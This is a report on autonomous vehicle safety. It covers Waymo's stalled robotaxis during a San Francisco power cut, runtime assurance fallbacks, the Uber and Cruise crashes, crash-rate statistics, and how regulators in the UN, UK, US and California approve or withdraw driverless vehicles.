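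Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell California's regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a regulatory filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars waited for staff.

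The stops disrupted emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because taking no new passengers doesn't clear cars off the street.

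A simple example shows how reasonable requests can lead to this result. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help at one in ten. That makes ten requests a minute. If staff can answer only six, about 90 cars will be waiting after half an hour. The queue eventually levels off at 200 cars, only because stopped cars send no new requests, and each car then waits about 33 minutes. On a normal day, when hardly any signals are dark, the same staff would have little to do. A company that sets its staffing by the average day assumes that its cars need help independently, but a power cut, an earthquake or a faulty update can make many of them need help at once.

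No published evidence suggests that the cars' software failed on a large scale to recognise dark signals. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the event showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

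Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often, which raises the decision rate. It may also raise the risk of a crash, depending on how often the staff's answers had prevented a mistake, but Waymo's filing contains no figure for that. If staff nearly always told the cars to go, the company can safely drop most of the requests.

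### Switching before recovery becomes impossible

Aviation engineers use a method called runtime assurance to decide when a fallback should take over. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a monitor switches control to a simpler backup when the aircraft nears danger. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, as long as these can keep the aircraft safe whatever the complex controller does. Lui Sha described an early form in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the standards organisation ASTM published a version for aircraft in 2017.

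The difficult part is the switching condition. Let *S* be the set of safe states, such as all positions and speeds at which a drone is outside a forbidden zone. Let *R* be the recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the drone in *S* from then on. *R* is smaller than *S*, because a drone can still be outside the zone but too fast to stop in time. The monitor must therefore switch before the drone leaves *R*, not when it leaves *S*. As the monitor checks only at intervals and switching takes time, the rule is:

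switch now if the complex controller could take the drone outside *R* before the backup can take effect after the next check

Suppose a drone flies towards the zone at 20 m/s and its backup can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the brakes can take up to 0.3 seconds to act, and the complex controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, the drone could travel another 6 metres and reach 20.9 m/s. It would then need 55 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the backup about 61 metres from the zone. If the measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, that distance rises to 66 metres. A monitor that waited until 40 metres would switch while the drone was still outside the zone, but the drone would enter it at 11 m/s or more.

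Switching too early is also a problem because it interrupts normal flight. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system constantly predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and takes over only when waiting any longer would make a crash unavoidable. Its designers wanted it not to interfere with ordinary flying, since pilots would otherwise be tempted to turn it off. The system has been in service since 2014 and has saved at least ten pilots.

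In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that steers an aircraft as it taxis. In their demonstration, the monitors and backup kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. Taxiing is a relatively easy case because an aircraft on the ground can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup needs a manoeuvre it can keep up, such as climbing or circling, and eventually a place to land.

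Uber's test car had most of the parts of such a system. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as an independent monitor and a simple backup, but the car lacked the switch. Uber and Volvo considered the braking system incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because their radars could interfere with each other and partly because the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber's own emergency logic was not an adequate substitute because it relied on the same faulty path predictions as the normal driving software, and its one-second delay began when the car was already at or beyond the last point where it could stop in time.

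The Cruise crash exposes a different weakness, since a backup is safe only if the monitor correctly identifies the situation. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but not when a person is under the car. If the monitor can't rule that out, it needs a backup that is acceptable whether or not someone is there. After a collision, that usually means staying still.

### Recalls, suspensions and crash rates

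In February 2026, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas would have had. Using local drivers is fairer than using a national average, but the group includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers, so the result doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

Such figures are uncertain because serious crashes are rare. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The results for all injuries are more precise because they are based on more crashes. But none of these figures include the harm from abstention, such as when an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late because it was stuck behind a stalled car.

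A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked the company to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact. One question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time, before it detected any child.

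None of these events shows a company withholding its service because it lacked evidence of safety. Waymo suspended service during the power cut when its cars were already causing problems. Uber stopped testing after a death. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after California had suspended its permit. Gradual expansion is the closest thing to such a refusal. Waymo carried its own employees on freeways before it offered freeway trips to the public in November 2025. Companies have little reason to announce that they delayed a launch because of weak evidence, so such refusals may be more common than the public record suggests.

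### Who can refuse or withdraw approval

If companies rarely refuse, it matters what regulators do when the evidence is inconclusive. The main regimes differ on this point.

| Rules | Before release | If safety remains unproven | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Authority assesses the maker's safety evidence | No approval | Authority can withdraw approval |
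| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorises the vehicle | No authorisation | Government can change, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| US federal law | Maker certifies that it meets existing standards | Release is usually legal | Regulator can investigate and order a recall |
| California | Company needs state permits | No permit | State can restrict, suspend or revoke permits |

A UN working party approved the text of the new regulation in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. The text requires manufacturers to present a structured safety case, show that they manage safety properly, pass tests and report on how their vehicles perform in use. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Like other UN vehicle regulations, this one takes effect only in countries that apply it.

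The British Act sets a similar standard. An authorised vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's comparison with all human drivers would not by itself show that its vehicles meet this standard. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and separate permits allow pilot passenger services before then.

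US federal law puts the burden of proof on the regulator. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, which contain no general test of driving software. They need an exemption only if a design departs from those standards, for example by leaving out required controls. NHTSA can demand crash reports and order a recall, but to force one it has to show that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. In the terms of the hospital example, a system that nobody has shown to be either safe or harmful is allowed on the road. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised NHTSA's guidance for offering no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and found that Arizona's weak oversight had contributed to the crash.

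California fills part of the gap. The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk. It can also take smaller steps. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to reduce its operations. When it suspended Cruise's permit that October, one reason was that Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the second movement, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. When a regulator relies on a company's evidence, gaps in that evidence can lead it to approve something it should refuse.

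The power cut has already affected how the commission reviews requests. According to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), its staff asked Waymo for more information on rider safety during disruptions while considering one of the company's requests. Waymo supplied the information in May 2026, and the staff reopened the matter for comments before deciding.

San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet and are tested in exercises with the city. Since July 2026, California law has given companies two minutes after an official emergency message to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. During the power cut, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had sent the first such message about a fire. The two-minute rule will help only if cars waiting for remote staff can still move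 out of the way.
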